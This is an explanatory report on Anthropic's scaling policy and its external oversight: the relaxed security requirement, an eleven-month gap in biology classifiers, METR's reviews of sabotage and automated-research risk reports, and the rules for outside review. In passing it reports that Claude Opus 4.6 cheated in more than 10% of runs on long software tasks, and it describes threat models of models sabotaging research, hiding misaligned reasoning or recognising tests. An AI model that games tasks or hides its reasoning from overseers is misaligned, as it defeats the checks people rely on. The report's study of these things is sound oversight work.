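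In the changelog, Anthropic argued that such protection was unnecessary for these threats. The CBRN threat involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. The threats linked to automated AI research generally don't involve stolen weights, because the AI system sabotages work from inside the company.

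The first argument has a weakness. Anthropic's Safeguards Report considered the possibility that a thief might make a stolen model widely available without its safeguards. It judged this unlikely because the weights are hard to steal and Anthropic would expect to notice the copy and have it shut down. But a single employee with access could steal the weights, so the small number of such employees is only partly reassuring. Even so, staff needed a second person's approval and a physical security key to reach the weights, and their access expired automatically.

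The timing also leaves Anthropic open to the objection that it relaxed a requirement just before it would have had to meet it. A published opinion from an independent security specialist would have helped to answer that objection. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", and neither its public notice nor the changelog mentions any outside expert. The policy did require Anthropic to get the Board's approval for the change and to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The pledge on expert input didn't require Anthropic to ask anyone else, because it covered assessments of models and safeguards, not amendments to the policy.

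Anthropic has described wider consultation on a later loosening of its safeguards, when it adjusted the biology classifier for its Claude Fable 5 model to block fewer harmless requests. It sought feedback from experts inside and outside the company, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

### Eleven months without classifiers

In the most serious known failure of the ASL-3 safeguards, the biological classifiers were not running on a large body of traffic. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* disclosed that they did not screen the conversations of contractors who converse with Claude or rate its answers to produce feedback for the company. The gap lasted from May 2025, when the safeguards came into use, until April 2026.

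The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges were involved. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even someone seeking help with an already known type of weapon. Anthropic had promised to vet users manually before exempting them from the classifiers.

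After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but thought it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. It revised its February 2026 estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because that estimate had overlooked the feedback platforms.

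This was a grave lapse by Anthropic's own earlier standard. In May 2025, the company wrote that if its output classifiers went down and harmful questions were answered, it would consider this worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It also said it expected such events to be rare. This exposure lasted for months, though only contractors had access.

Neither The Next Web nor Mowshowitz identifies who discovered the gap. In April 2026, an outsider alerted Anthropic to a separate problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. That tip may have prompted a wider search, but neither account connects it to the gap's discovery.

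Neither account mentions an outside check that covered the contractors' traffic. Even very good red-teaming would probably have missed the fault, because red-teamers attack a classifier that someone has switched on for them. The Safeguards Report provided for internal checks, including a list of where Anthropic had deployed its models and tests for consistent protection across its products, but these failed to catch the problem for eleven months. An auditor who sampled real traffic and checked whether each safeguard was running would have been more likely to find it. Version 2.2 anticipated an audit of that kind for the security controls, but not for the deployment safeguards.

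## Outside review of Anthropic's written risk judgments

People who test a model or try to break its safeguards produce evidence, and Anthropic decides what that evidence shows. An outside reviewer reads the company's written case for its conclusion, checks whether the evidence supports each claim, and looks for risks the case leaves out. For example, a model's virology score can be accurate but still be a poor reason to conclude that the model is safe.

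Under version 2.0, Anthropic sent at least one Capability Report to METR and the two government institutes for feedback, but it did not publish their views on the argument. METR later published three reviews of other risk documents, each when the model was already in public use. In all three, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the reasoning.

| Document | METR's review | Redactions METR assessed | View of Anthropic's case |
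|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Small ones, all justified | Mostly adequate |
| Sabotage report, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Five, all acceptable | Several weak steps |
| Automated research section, February 2026 Risk Report | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | None | Inadequate |

### The 2025 pilot

The pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might spoil safety research or poison the data used to train its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. The policy did not yet require such a report, and in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) the company called it practice for possible future obligations.

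METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes unusually broad access. METR received the unredacted report, a draft of the Alignment Stress Testing team's critique, and internal evidence that Anthropic had used to rule out a higher autonomy threshold. It could also talk to Apollo Research about the early snapshot of Opus 4. The redactions mostly covered how Anthropic trains its models, and METR agreed that publishing those details could help competitors.

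METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. To check the answers, it arranged to interview employees who had not seen them. METR still had to take a good deal on trust, because it had completed only one interview by the time it published and could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had increased between models. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

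METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

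An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues; the published version listed three and nine. METR still thought Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned reasoning, or to recognise tests, without showing any sign of this in its written reasoning. It considered this unlikely, and also thought the model too limited to pose a significant sabotage risk. Opus 4 had already been on the market for five months, so the review could not influence its release, though it could improve Anthropic's account of the risk.

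### The Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, and METR began its review the next day. METR read the five redacted passages and asked more than two dozen questions. It accepted all the redactions but thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one with little downside.

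METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes two main objections. The first is that Anthropic relied heavily on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognised them or how this changed its behaviour. METR knew of bad behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there might be more. On one set of long software tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. The second objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities. Its main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably.

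In private answers to METR, Anthropic said that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less skilled at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, and METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) summarized the two resulting reviews and recommended that readers use the one covering the original version. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence no reviewer could have had before the release.

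### The missing survey answer

METR's third review, published in May 2026, concerned the risk that AI could automate research and development (R&D). Very rapid progress in weapons design, or in AI itself, could upset the global balance of power or lead to humans losing control. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic had judged the risk of such a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models to be very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, which it used as an early indicator for other fields because it understood that field best.

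Anthropic's own tests no longer gave much support to this argument. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if the score had been below 0.6. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met this threshold.

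METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how the company arrived at zero. Five of the 16 at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, but not the people whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

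One of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. The correction concerns only one response, but it matters because the survey was Anthropic's main evidence and readers needed to know about the unresolved doubt.

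The survey would have been flawed even with a correct count, because its lowest answer option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, although a 45% chance would hardly support a finding of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading above the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But it would have been sceptical even of a neutrally worded survey, because its earlier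 experiments on programmers' productivity had found that people judge AI's effect on their own work poorly.

METR also found a gap in the argument. AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for instance if models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers did not rule this out. Anthropic also did not explain why automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in fields such as biology.

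METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Anthropic had privately shared further evidence, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, but METR still needed evidence from outside the company. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of science.

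The agreement therefore does little to show that the original decision was right. If METR had reviewed the case before release, it could have run its own tests but could not have known how months of public use would go. It wrote that without the outside evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical.

Anthropic received METR's draft list of objections on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. METR expected the company to disclose the missing answer and clarify that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the supporting software. It wrote one review of the original text and another that accounted for the expected changes. In its summary of the two reviews, METR (2026) again directed readers to the first, so that the corrections would not hide the original error.

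In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information and to veto publication entirely. It did not use the veto, and it required only one change, to a minor point about how it had trained Opus 4.6. METR could say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if a finished review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

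### What replaced the 2024 pledge

By the time METR's third review came out, the 2024 pledge was no longer in force. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, due every three to six months, and set rules for outside reviews of them. The rules list almost the same questions METR had answered in the pilot, including whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, was still the latest on its policy page in mid-November.

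| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside input during assessments | "will solicit" | External tests "as appropriate" |
| Outside feedback on the written case | Sought "in general" | "usually" sought |
| Passing that feedback to the Board and the Trust | Required | Required only for internal feedback |
| Full external review | No provision | Required in limited circumstances |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | None | Yes, for full reviews |

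The new policy has weaker requirements for everyday outside advice but stronger ones for formal review. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer still receive any outside comments before they approve a Risk Report, but they no longer have to share those comments with the directors and trustees.

Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to arrange a full external review if a Risk Report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". A report counts as significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the Board or the Trust can decide whether a report meets that definition. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

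Linking the two conditions makes some sense, because outsiders need a reviewer less when they can see the argument themselves. But the rule leaves out other dangers. Anthropic could redact most of its analysis of biological weapons without having to arrange a review, as long as its models remained below the threshold for AI research.

Anthropic has also changed that threshold. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Under version 3.4, models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if overall AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The second test would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic argues that the threshold should detect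 runaway acceleration, which a steady pace would not show. That aim is reasonable, but the threshold is less suitable as a trigger for outside review, because models could be doing much of Anthropic's research before anyone outside had to check the company's reasoning.

There is no public record of Anthropic finding that the threshold has been crossed, so there is no evidence that a full review has become mandatory. In February 2026 it judged that its models were below the threshold. In August, according to The Next Web, the company estimated that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

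When a full review does take place, these rules apply:

- The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The same goes for the individual reviewers and their superiors, who must also have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company.
- Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income, reputation and success.
- Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Since version 3.4, it may divide a report between several reviewers, provided that at least one of them sees each part.
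- Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days.
- Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

METR's two 2026 reviews did not meet the last of these standards, because Anthropic could have vetoed them. Under the timetable, even a mandatory review normally starts after the two executives have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

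Version 3.4 still includes the 2024 promise of an annual procedural review by a third party, but as of 13 November 2026, Anthropic's policy page lists no such review.

### The Trust's unused power

Version 3.0 only required Anthropic to consult the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when choosing reviewers. Under version 3.2, in effect since 29 April 2026, the Trust must approve the choice. The Trust can also request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, even when the policy does not require one. This power to request reviews is the strongest outside check in the current policy, because Anthropic's management no longer has sole control over whether a review happens. But the Trust may choose a private review, so the public would not necessarily learn the result.

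The Trust had not used this power when Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so for the next report. He was grateful for how much the company had disclosed, some of it alarming, but complained that it sometimes conceded versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Anthropic included a review by Claude, which shared one of his concerns about the safety tests, but Claude is the company's own product. An outside reviewer with access to the redacted material could have pressed Anthropic on these points, and on whether the eleven months without biological classifiers were a sign of wider problems.

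Mowshowitz also expects AI companies to rewrite or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reasons to relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. His point applies to external review because Anthropic can postpone a mandatory review by changing its definition of a highly capable model.

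### How much weight reviews carry

Anthropic wrote in the policy that it wants reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, but it did not promise them any particular weight with the executives who make the decision. It called the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures existed for such reviews. METR's work shows that a review can correct errors and reveal weak evidence, but has not yet shown that one can delay or prevent a release.

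Biological and chemical risks have had less public scrutiny of this kind. Outside researchers, without an invitation from Anthropic, examined its judgment that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could not replace the rare expertise needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. They used only public evidence and agreed that the company was probably right. But they found that the judgment depended heavily on perhaps fewer than ten specialists, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons.

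They were more concerned that Anthropic had disclosed outside assessments of other risks, such as autonomy, but none for these weapons. There may have been one that Anthropic did not disclose; it took four months to reveal the government institutes' tests of its classifiers. The researchers wanted at least one outside assessor to see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. They cited SecureBio's report on a recent Risk Report as a description of how this could work.

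Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require more outside review than its own policy does. It wants every large developer to engage an independent evaluator regularly, regardless of how capable its models are or how much of its risk report it redacts. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the most capable models and publish a review.

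Anthropic also suggested that governments rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, so that developers could not choose the most lenient. Its enforcement options included letting an agency fine a company, or stop it from deploying further models, if the evaluator had too little time or access. The framework states that "self-assessment is not enough", but under Anthropic's own policy a company that stays below the threshold for AI research can still rely on self-assessment unless the Trust intervenes.
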